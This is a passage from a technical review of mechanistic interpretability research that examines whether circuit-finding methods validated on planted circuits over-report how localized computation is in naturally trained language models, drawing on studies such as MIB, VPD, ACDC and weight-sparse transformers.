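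In *MIB*, DAS found only faint signs of the carry variable in Llama 3.1, and every method performed at chance in Gemma 2. *MIB* suggests that these models may not use such a variable or may encode it nonlinearly, and expresses hope that more complex feature spaces will do better. But a flexible enough map might succeed in either case, so its success wouldn't show which explanation was right.

### Many explanations of one small network

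Returning to whole neurons doesn't remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a simpler logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total.

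Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its variables. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". They tested two algorithms and found 159 minimal assignments that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

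Networks trained with wider hidden layers had more explanations. Going from two to five neurons per layer raised the median from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal assignment in the second.

Some of these numbers exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit counts as new even if its only difference from another is an extra connection that has no effect, and XOR has just four basic inputs to rule out wrong labels. Networks trained on several logical operations at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, so a language model that performs many tasks may be more constrained. But two different algorithms that both pass every swap in the same network are hard to dismiss, and choosing the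 simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

This undermines the claim that a flexible method has found *the* right units. It also means that heads and neurons aren't a safe default, because researchers who restrict themselves to architectural parts can still end up with several incompatible circuits.

### Whether restrictions solve the problem

Defenders of flexible units can reply that they don't have to allow every possible unit. The most common restriction is linearity, and it does rule some things out. Linear DAS failed to find Gemma 2's carry variable, which shows that it can't find just any variable researchers look for. But the three competing sums and the dormant pathway use linear directions, so linearity isn't enough. It may also exclude real variables that a model encodes nonlinearly.

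Minimality favours explanations that use few parts on each input, but on its own it can favour a bad explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate piece for every training input, each chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input. Only one piece is important at a time, so the decomposition looks extremely simple, but it is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works.

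Adversarial ablation excludes this decomposition. The pieces for other inputs are supposed to be unimportant, so the adversary can leave any of them on, and they would interfere with the output. VPD also avoids the dormant pathway in the earlier example, because it weakens existing weights instead of inserting activations from another input. Removing the weights that read neuron b would change nothing on ordinary inputs, so VPD could give them an importance of zero.

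There is some evidence that these restrictions work in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, VPD consistently used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those that activated at least once per million tokens. They ran the same comparison with transcoders, which replace MLP layers with wider, sparser ones, and the number of features used grew roughly in line with the number available. VPD's count therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the number of pieces available.

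The restrictions still don't guarantee one answer. Suppose components A and B, in different layers, both compute s, and a later layer uses the larger value. VPD can mark A as important and B as unimportant, because the output is right whatever the adversary does to B. It can also do the reverse. Marking both as important would also be valid, but the minimality loss discourages it. VPD could therefore report one compact mechanism where the network has two copies, which is the kind of bias toward localization that critics suspect in other methods.

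The adversarial test also gets harder to pass the longer the adversary searches. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore affect the output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random interference from parts of the network that do almost nothing, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

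Separate runs of VPD also produce different pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with the most similar one from a run with another random seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained pieces but far from 1. The read and write directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. The researchers suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

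The claim that attention computations span several heads doesn't require a unique decomposition. It would be more convincing if the same heads shared a source of attention to recent tokens in every run, even when the runs produced different pieces. A harder test would penalize VPD for spreading a piece over several heads. If pieces confined to single heads reproduced the model just as well, the spread would reflect the choice of units more than the network's organization.

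## How localized computation is in naturally trained models

Assigning a variable to a single head is a mild simplification if ordinary training usually puts each step of a task in one or two heads. But if training usually spreads steps over many components, or keeps several copies of them, then planted circuits differ from natural ones in how steps are arranged across components, which is what circuit-finding methods identify. Most of the evidence is about heads and MLP layers, so it helps show whether steps are split or copied across them. A smaller part is about neurons and single weights.

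### Early evidence, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues gave an early detailed account of a behaviour in a language model trained on ordinary text. They traced by hand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete names, and sorted the 26 attention heads they found, out of the model's 144, into seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Four induction heads, using information from two previous-token heads, detect the same repetition by another route. Four more heads carry the result to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its probability, while two negative heads lower it. The other eight are backup heads.

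This circuit is localized in that it includes only a minority of the model's heads, and each class of heads has an understandable job. But no single head carries out a whole step. Three heads move the name, and two groups of heads find the repetition. So even before any ablation, the circuit both divides work among heads and has several active heads doing the same job.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, describe the backup heads as largely inactive on ordinary runs. When Wang and colleagues ablated the main name movers, the backup heads became active and restored the model's performance. McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation, which they called the hydra effect. After they ablated an important head or layer, another component took over its function. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches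 off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backups.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of language models, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from normalization and involved no backup component. Before computing its output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the first coordinate is the score of the right answer. Rescaling makes the score 3/5 = 0.6. Removing a head that wrote (1, 1) leaves (2, 3), which has length 3.61, so the score becomes 2/3.61 = 0.55. At the old scale it would have fallen to 2/5 = 0.4. Rescaling therefore removes most of the expected loss, even though the other components' outputs haven't changed. This makes a small effect after ablation weak evidence of a second copy of the computation, unless researchers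 also find the component that took over.

In another early result, from 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where causal tests located a fact did not predict the layers where changing the weights edited it most successfully. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites this as a warning to researchers who want to use circuits for targeted changes. The result is weaker evidence about whether facts are distributed, because an edit can override a variable without changing the place that holds it. In the adding network, for example, a researcher could raise every answer by 5 by editing a layer long after the one that computes s, even if s had a single location.

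### The same tests on compiled and natural circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied the same three statistical tests to two planted circuits from compiled Tracr networks and four natural circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The units of analysis were attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them.

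Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. If it does, each should get the higher task score about half the time across many inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance still varies with the full model's from input to input. If it does, some information about the task lies outside the circuit.

The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the added connections, and recorded how much the score changed. The added paths should be useless, so these changes give a baseline for the effect of removing a useless connection. A circuit fails if removing one of its own connections changes the score no more than this baseline.

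| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the last task, the model reads a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73.

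The contrast is large, but several things could produce it. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the full model on every input would fail the equivalence test because it never scored higher than the model, even though it reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. The independence failures are more informative because they show that the published circuits for three of the four natural tasks left out something relevant, which could be part of a split computation, a minority share of it or a backup copy.

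The minimality failures point to mistakes in the circuits themselves. The name-completion circuit contained unnecessary connections and left out information that mattered, so a better search might find a smaller circuit that also passes more tests. Shi and colleagues removed 20% of the connections from two of the natural circuits with little effect. They also stress that the natural circuits were far from random subnetworks. Compiled networks can pass these tests easily because almost nothing outside the circuit could contribute to the computation. SIIT models, which have trained weights everywhere, would be a fairer comparison.

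How localized a computation appears also depends on the choice of prompts, and the published circuits describe behaviour on narrow templates. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the inputs on which the circuits for names, years and documentation each differed most from the full model. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that study found that the name-completion circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs. The full model handles more cases than the circuit does, and the extra cases may need components that the original templates never exercised.

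### Why one search finds several circuits

Repeated searches on the same task often find different circuits, though they should find the same one if the task had a single compact mechanism. They differ partly because of how the searches work. In the earlier example where heads A and B both compute s, ACDC discards whichever head it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep the other. Each run therefore produces one compact circuit, and the two copies become apparent only when runs disagree.

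Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer of GPT-2 and kept the threshold fixed. With swapped activations, the name-completion circuits had 353 connections on average, and 174 connections appeared in every circuit. About half of the connections in a typical circuit therefore depended on the arbitrary order in which the heads were tested.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined whether such differences affect what the circuits compute. It used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a task of copying from meaningless sequences of words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The researchers made one set of prompts for each of four word-frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed the bands. They ran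 ACDC three times on each set for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. Changing the frequency band therefore made little more difference than drawing a new sample from the same band. Connections that appeared for only one band were also unstable, with only 1–2% recurring in all three runs.

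The researchers then added the connections found for one band to the core common to all conditions, and tested the result on every band. The average improvement on other prompt sets was 81% to 97% as large as on the original set, depending on the model. If rare words had their own mechanism, the connections found for them should have helped mainly with rare words. Connections that most of the prompt sets shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

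The tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two tasks, and the circuit comparison detected the difference.

So the peripheral components of these circuits vary from run to run, but the central mechanism is quite stable. It consists of previous-token heads and induction heads, the same two kinds of head as in the two-layer circuit for A B C A B. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism belonged to the core shared by every condition.

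Removing the discovered circuits also gave evidence against a second complete copy running elsewhere in the models. When the researchers replaced the activations on a circuit's connections with those from a prompt without the repetition, accuracy fell to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. If a second copy had been running outside the circuit, as in the example with A and B, the models should have kept some of their ability. The test could have missed a dormant backup, which might react only when a signal is missing altogether and not when another signal replaces it.

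### Two accurate circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for alternative circuits. Their method uses gradient descent to choose which connections to keep and sets every other connection to zero. It favors small circuits that can perform the task alone and without which the model can't perform it. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

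Chen and colleagues found two circuits for name completion in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each answered every test sentence correctly. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. The overlap was between 5.1% and 7.5% for seven grammar tasks and 11.0% for completing Python documentation, and the circuits for these tasks had accuracies from 91.3% to 100%. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for one task, all active on ordinary runs, and that backup heads can't explain this.

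The two circuits shared twice as many connections as random selection would predict, even though the search penalized sharing. The model has about 32,500 connections, and two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance. In a run of 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, where random selection would almost certainly give none. Those 11 alone completed more than 90% of the sentences correctly, though Chen and colleagues emphasize how small this common part is.

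They then reduced the 11 connections to three. The input feeds the first MLP layer, that layer feeds head 7 of layer 10, and the head feeds the output. With everything else set to zero, this chain was still right 86.7% of the time.

A likely explanation is that the chain counts names. It supplies the content that the head copies but not the information that determines where the head attends, so the head should attend about equally to every position. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as one of the two negative heads, which lower the probability of the names they copy. A negative head that attends evenly would lower "John" twice, because it occurs twice, and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score (−1 against −2). If so, the chain solves the task by a shortcut that differs from the published algorithm, and its accuracy in isolation doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses it.

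In the full model, cutting any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. It isn't clear why a second cut does so much more damage, since the three connections form a single chain and cutting one should already disable it.

Chen and colleagues also tried to show that the three connections are dispensable. When they excluded them from the search, they couldn't find an accurate circuit for the whole task. They succeeded only after dividing the sentences into those that introduce the right name first and those that introduce it second. This division makes the task easier because the answer in the first group is always the first name, so a circuit can copy it by position without detecting which name is repeated. The result shows that different prompts permit different circuits, but it is weaker evidence of two mechanisms for the original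 task.

### What kind of spread would explain this

The two large circuits don't behave like simple duplicates, because the larger one doesn't keep working when the smaller one is removed. After Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below guessing, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, but the drop could also have a cause that doesn't require the circuits to share any connections.

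Suppose two separate groups of connections each add 4 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and the rest of the network subtracts 5. The results are:

- full model: 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, right
- either group alone: 4, right
- either group removed: 4 − 5 = −1, wrong

The model's lead for the right answer is split between the two groups, but a whole set of standard tests can't reveal the split. Each group looks sufficient because it gives the right answer alone, and necessary because the model fails without it. A researcher who found only one group would therefore have good reason to call it the circuit for the task. Negative heads like those in GPT-2 make such a case plausible.

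Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument along similar lines. They assume that each connection adds a small amount to the final scores and that these contributions add up approximately linearly. The number of possible sets of connections then grows so fast with model size that many different sets must have nearly the same total. If the right answer scores well above the others, small differences in the total don't change it. Accurate alternative circuits should therefore be common in large networks, including ones that nobody would describe as having several mechanisms.

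The scoring rule also matters, because fewer alternative circuits qualify when they must reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues tried a different gradient-based search, called edge pruning, on name completion. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

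Together with the copying experiments, this is good evidence against a unique circuit at the level of single connections. It supports splitting more than duplication. It doesn't show how many heads share a particular variable, because two circuits can use the same heads but differ in most of the connections between them.

### Shared components and changing neurons

Computation looks more localized when measured by counting components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, logic, name completion and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers ranked all the heads and MLP layers by estimated effect and kept the top 10%. They then selected the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

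This common set covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the researchers estimated effects using EAP with integrated gradients, and 78.4% when they used relevance patching. For most tasks, zeroing the set did more harm than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. The models reused the same components across examples, as a model with a planted circuit would.

But those components weren't specific to the task. Zeroing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

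This lack of specificity is different from spreading one variable over many components. An MLP layer can carry a variable for addition in one direction and a variable for logic in another, and both would still be localized to that layer. The finding concerns tasks sharing components, which could involve superposition. InterpBench can't be used to test for such sharing because each of its models has only one task.

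The same analysis of neurons inside the MLP layers showed the reverse pattern. Zeroing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than zeroing another task's neurons, depending on the attribution method. But the common set covered only about 4% of each example's circuit.

The rule of keeping 10% probably exaggerates this inconsistency. The models have between 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons, so each example's circuit contained at least 23,000. If only a thousand neurons matter, the rest of the circuit consists of neurons whose tiny effects are mostly noise, and these will change from example to example. The recurring 4% is a fairly compact set, even though a circuit for a single example looks scattered. It amounts to roughly 900 to 2,700 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Yet zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size did, and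 the difference was about half the models' original accuracy.

The components selected also depended heavily on the attribution method. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits for two different tasks from EAP with integrated gradients shared 56%. MLP layers made up more than 90% of that method's circuits in the Gemma models, so some of the sharing between tasks may reflect the method's tendency to select them. The broad contrast between components and neurons held for both methods, and also when the researchers replaced activations with their means.

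In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. VPD's attention pieces span several heads, which suggests that units crossing component boundaries may do better, but nobody has run the same test on those pieces.

### Sparse and dense models at equal loss

Training a comparable model under pressure to localize computation is another way to judge whether natural models spread it out. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* did this with 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

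In a sparse and a dense model of similar ability, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss on each task when all other activations were replaced with their means. The circuit's nodes were much finer than heads and included single neurons, single channels within a head, and the individual residual stream coordinates that a component reads from or writes to. An edge was a single nonzero weight.

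The 16-fold difference in circuit size held across the range of losses tested, so a model can reach this level of performance with far more compact circuits than ordinary training produces. Ablating the few nodes in a sparse circuit severely impaired performance on the task, which indicates that those nodes are necessary for it.

Part of the difference comes from counting each weight as an edge. Suppose one neuron passes a number to another through a residual stream with 100 coordinates. If the number has a coordinate to itself, the circuit needs 2 edges, one to write the number and one to read it. If the number lies along a direction that crosses all 100 coordinates, an exact circuit needs 200 edges, 100 to write it and 100 to read it, although it still carries only one number. There is no reason for a dense model's directions to line up with the stream's coordinates. The 16-fold figure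 therefore combines extra edges from this misalignment with those from superposition and from additional neurons that contribute to the computation, without showing how much each contributes.

We also can't infer how many heads a circuit uses from its number of weights. A dense circuit with 16 times as many weights as the sparse circuit might use the same one or two heads but need more of their internal parts.

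Even the sparse models reused parts. The string-closing circuit relies on two neurons and two attention channels, and it uses nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. Only some nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* compares a sparse model with a matched dense model, both trained on simple stories, and uses Pythia-70m as another dense control. The contrast between sparse and dense models therefore extends beyond Python code, but it remains a result about single weights.

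### Differences between tasks and between model sizes

How localized computation is clearly depends on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* zeroed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Addition was the only one of the six tasks for which this mainly affected the task itself, removing 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five, zeroing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Logic had a consistent set of components, but zeroing them barely hurt performance compared with zeroing random ones.

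Name completion gave a different result. Zeroing its recurring neurons had no effect on accuracy, but its heads and MLP layers did matter. This fits the 2022 account, in which attention heads perform the task, because the neuron-level circuits contained only MLP neurons. Studying the task only at the neuron level would therefore have missed its mechanism. Whether a computation looks localized can depend on whether the chosen unit includes the part of the network where it happens.

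The effect of model size on localization is harder to assess, because larger models also have more components to search. The Pythia circuits for copying are an example. The last column is the average share multiplied by the number of connections in the model.

| Model | Layers and heads per layer | Connections in the model | Share in the circuit | Approximate number in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
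| 70M | 6 and 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| 160M | 12 and 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,400 |
| 410M | 24 and 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,500 |
| 1B | 16 and 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 900 |
| 1.4B | 24 and 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,300 |

The copying circuit uses a smaller share of the available connections in models that have more of them, so by that measure copying becomes more localized. But the circuit in the 1.4-billion-parameter model has more than five times as many connections as the one in the smallest model. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer heads than the 410-million-parameter model, and its circuit is much smaller. Circuit size seems to follow the number of layers and heads more closely than the number of parameters, although this comparison is rough because the researchers chose a separate pruning threshold for each model.

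Circuits found for different sets of prompts overlap less in larger models. In the smallest model, 65.5% of the connections found for any set appeared for every set, compared with 15.4% in the largest. The connections common to every set recovered 71.4% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 13.7% in the largest, and the larger models also needed connections shared by most sets but not all. More heads and layers apparently give a model more interchangeable routes for the same information. Longer training may have a similar effect. In OLMo-2-1B, whose training checkpoints are public, the reuse of components across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined.

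Evidence from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters is scarcer and weaker. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied a social bias in which language models continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". They used EAP to find the most important connections in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and report that the circuits become more distributed with scale. They base this mainly on the range of layers involved. The main stages run from layer 3 to layer 11 in GPT-2 Small, and from layer 2 to layer 31 in Llama-3 8B. Both ranges cover most of the network, so the range in Llama-3 8B may be wider mainly because that model has more layers.

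Faithfulness didn't follow model size when Prama and colleagues kept only the 30 strongest connections and measured how far the bias score moved from the full model's. For positive statements about "us", the gap was 0.142 in Llama-2 7B, 0.150 in Llama-3 8B, 0.168 in GPT-2 Small and 0.214 in GPT-2 Large. The full models differ in how biased they are, so these gaps don't measure what share of the bias each circuit captures. Still, there is no sign that a small circuit captures less in the larger models. Swapping activations on the selected connections reduced the bias more than swapping random ones, but it also damaged general language ability. As in the models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the parts that mattered for one behaviour were also used for others.

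Location can also change while the task stays the same. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B and measured the effect of each connection during training. Circuits changed substantially, even for a gender task that the model already did with over 85% accuracy. Attention parts changed much more than MLP parts. Prama and colleagues found that the bias circuits changed too, even after fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts. A computation can move while staying localized, so these results aren't direct evidence for or against localization. But they suggest that the location of a natural circuit is partly an accident of training, which makes an arbitrary choice of head in a planted model seem less artificial.

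The clearest example of active copies in a larger model comes from longer prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues of Llama-2 7B as it reasoned step by step. Several pathways wrote the answer to the residual stream in parallel, each collecting it from a different part of the text, such as the question, the worked examples or the reasoning the model had already produced. The computation was spread out because the prompt contained the relevant information in several places. In name completion, the prompt is one short sentence with one place to find the answer, and most tasks that researchers use to study circuits are similar. These tasks may make naturally trained models look more localized than they are on ordinary text.

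## Whether methods validated on planted circuits over-report localized structure

Critics suspect that a method that does well on planted circuits will also report small circuits in models that spread their computation widely. No study appears to have measured this bias directly. Measuring it would require networks with a known, widely spread mechanism, so that researchers could compare how much of each network a method reports with how much the task uses. Existing studies show where the bias could enter and document some related errors.

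### Four heads or forty

Suppose two models have 100 attention heads each. In the first, four heads each contribute 25% of an effect, such as the preference for the right name in a sentence. In the second, 40 heads each contribute 2.5% of it. The contributions are additive, and the remaining heads contribute nothing.

A researcher uses a circuit-finding method to list the four most important heads in each model. Every listed head contributes to the effect, so the two lists look alike. When the researcher ablates all the other heads, the first model keeps 4 × 25% = 100% of the effect, and the second keeps 4 × 2.5% = 10%. The first circuit is much more faithful than the second, but the lists don't show this difference.

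Three things could lead a researcher to think the second model is localized. The simplest is the method's output format. A method that always returns the top four heads will return four heads for any network, even one that can't do the task. This can happen whether or not anyone has validated the method on planted circuits, and measuring faithfulness will usually reveal it.

Researchers can also fit a method's settings or trained weights to planted circuits. In the first model, any threshold between 0 and 25% separates the four heads from the rest, so they might choose 12.5%. Every head in the second model falls below that threshold, so the method returns an empty circuit, which would at least alert them to a problem. If they instead learn from the first model to keep 4% of the heads, the method returns only four of the 40 heads in the second.

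Thresholds are harder to carry over from planted models to language models because the architectures differ. Tan and colleagues point out that the program-based planted models have no normalization layers. Language models do, and in the earlier example of rescaling, removing a head lowered the right answer's score by only 0.05 with rescaling, compared with 0.2 without it. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore keep the head in a network without rescaling and discard it in one with rescaling, even though the head's output is the same in both.

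Finally, the benchmark can favour methods that assume few components. Suppose a method subtracts a penalty of 10 points for each head it keeps. In the first model, each true head contributes 25 points, so the method keeps all four, and the penalty helps it reject heads that seem to matter only because of noise. In the second model, each true head contributes 2.5 points, so the method keeps none. On a benchmark of models like the first, this method would beat a similar one without the penalty, and researchers would have a good reason to adopt it.

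The existing rankings don't show this pattern. Subnetwork probing penalizes every part it keeps, yet it did worse on InterpBench than ACDC. This is only weak evidence against the concern, because ACDC also discards connections with small effects, and subnetwork probing may have done worse for other reasons.

### What edge AUROC leaves out

Edge AUROC measures only how often a method ranks true connections above false ones, and researchers can calculate it for heads in the same way. If a method measures every effect exactly, it gives four heads a score of 0.25 in the first model and 40 heads a score of 0.025 in the second, and all the others get zero. The AUROC is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show how many of the ranked heads belong to the circuit. A researcher who stops after four heads in the second model misses 36 of the 40 heads in the circuit, even though the ranking is perfect.

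A method can also exaggerate how concentrated an effect is within a circuit without lowering its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, not on their sizes. Suppose the method gives the four heads in the first model scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. This wrongly attributes nearly the whole effect to one head, but the AUROC is still 1 because all four rank above the other 96.

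AUROC falls when a method ranks true connections low, so *MIB* treats it as partly a measure of completeness, meaning whether the circuit contains everything that matters. A method that over-reports localization produces incomplete circuits. But calculating completeness requires a full list of the relevant parts, and *MIB* acknowledges that it has no automated completeness score for its language models. Researchers can therefore count omissions only in the planted model, where the circuit is small by design.

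Estimated effects also contain errors, and these matter more when a computation is spread out. Suppose each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ, and each true head has an effect of d. The AUROC is then

Φ( d / (σ√2) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.025, the first model has d = 0.25 and an AUROC above 0.999. The second has d = 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.76, so the method misranks about a quarter of the pairs. If a benchmark contains only models like the first, researchers will see an almost perfect score with no hint of this weakness. Adding another hundred models of the same kind wouldn't help.

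The planted circuits that Tan and colleagues used to test methods are compact, with a median of 5.7% of the network's connections, but researchers can still use them to study what a method omits. When Tan and colleagues let EAP with integrated gradients keep 10% of the connections, instead of limiting it to the number in the true circuit, its median recall rose from 0.583 to 1, but its median precision fell from 0.583 to 0.289. Even on planted circuits, this method can usually include the whole circuit only by reporting one more than three times too large. Whether it reports too little or too much depends on the size the researcher requests.

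### The same methods on planted and natural models

*MIB* offers the closest thing to a direct comparison, because its circuit track runs the same methods on a planted model and on natural language models. For the planted model it reports AUROC. For the language models, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, while swapping in activations from another input everywhere else. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the connections, the main score is the circuit-model distance,

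CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

A CMD of 0 is best, but unlike AUROC, CMD depends on how widely the computation is spread across the model. If we measure circuit size in heads, then with a perfect ranking, faithfulness rises in a straight line to 1, after 4% of the heads in the first model and 40% in the second. The lowest possible CMD is therefore 0.02 in the first model and 0.20 in the second.

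Some behaviours in natural models appear quite compact on this measure. For name completion in Llama 3.1, the best methods had a CMD of 0.01, which could be up to 0.015 before rounding. The circuit with 10% of the connections has a weight of 0.075 in the calculation, so its faithfulness must have been within 0.015/0.075 = 0.2 of the full model's. For difficult science questions in the same model, the best CMD was 0.18. Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.75, which is what we get if even a random half of the connections recovers none of the behaviour.

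CMD can still reward false localization when a network contains copies. In the earlier example where heads A and B both compute s, whichever head a method ranks first brings faithfulness to 1 by itself. Ranking the other head last therefore doesn't worsen the method's score, while ranking both near the top takes up a place that could have gone to a component that computes another step.

The next table shows the results for name completion. Edge activation patching swaps the activations on each connection separately and measures the exact effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates this effect. Its three plain versions assume that the activation is replaced by its value on another input, its mean, or a value trained to harm performance as little as possible. Of the two versions with integrated gradients, one interpolates between two inputs and the other between two internal activations.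 Neuron attribution makes similar estimates for neurons, information flow routes compare the vectors that components write and read without any intervention, and uniform gradient sampling learns which connections to keep.

| Method | Planted model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
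| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, least harmful value | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, value on another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Neuron attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
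| Neuron attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The rankings partly agree. Integrated gradients on activations ranks first on the planted model and on Qwen, and ties for second on GPT-2. Neuron attribution does badly on every model. The rankings differ most on edge activation patching, which ranks first on GPT-2 but last on the planted model, where it does worse than random scores. EAP with means ranks second on the planted model but seventh of the ten methods on GPT-2.

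A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. *MIB* doesn't report these correlations, so the values below are calculated from the scores in the table.

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without edge activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and GPT-2 small | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Planted and Qwen 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
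| GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

With all ten methods included, the planted model agrees with Qwen more closely than GPT-2 does, so it doesn't stand out as unrepresentative. Without edge activation patching, the two natural models, GPT-2 and Qwen, agree closely and the planted model differs from both. The researchers ran edge activation patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, and they suggest that the smaller sample may explain its uneven results, which is some reason to exclude it. But a conclusion that depends on whether one method in ten is included isn't secure.

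*MIB* has a second score for the language models, the area under the faithfulness curve. It is higher for methods that find the parts that help produce the right answer, and it can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out parts that work against that answer. The ten methods' ranking by this score correlates with their ranking on the planted model at −0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.27 for Qwen.

Some of the disagreement must come from comparing different measures. All the CMD scores use activations from another input as replacements, which favours methods that make the same replacement when they search. The researchers expected this advantage, which can explain why EAP with means does so much worse on the language models.

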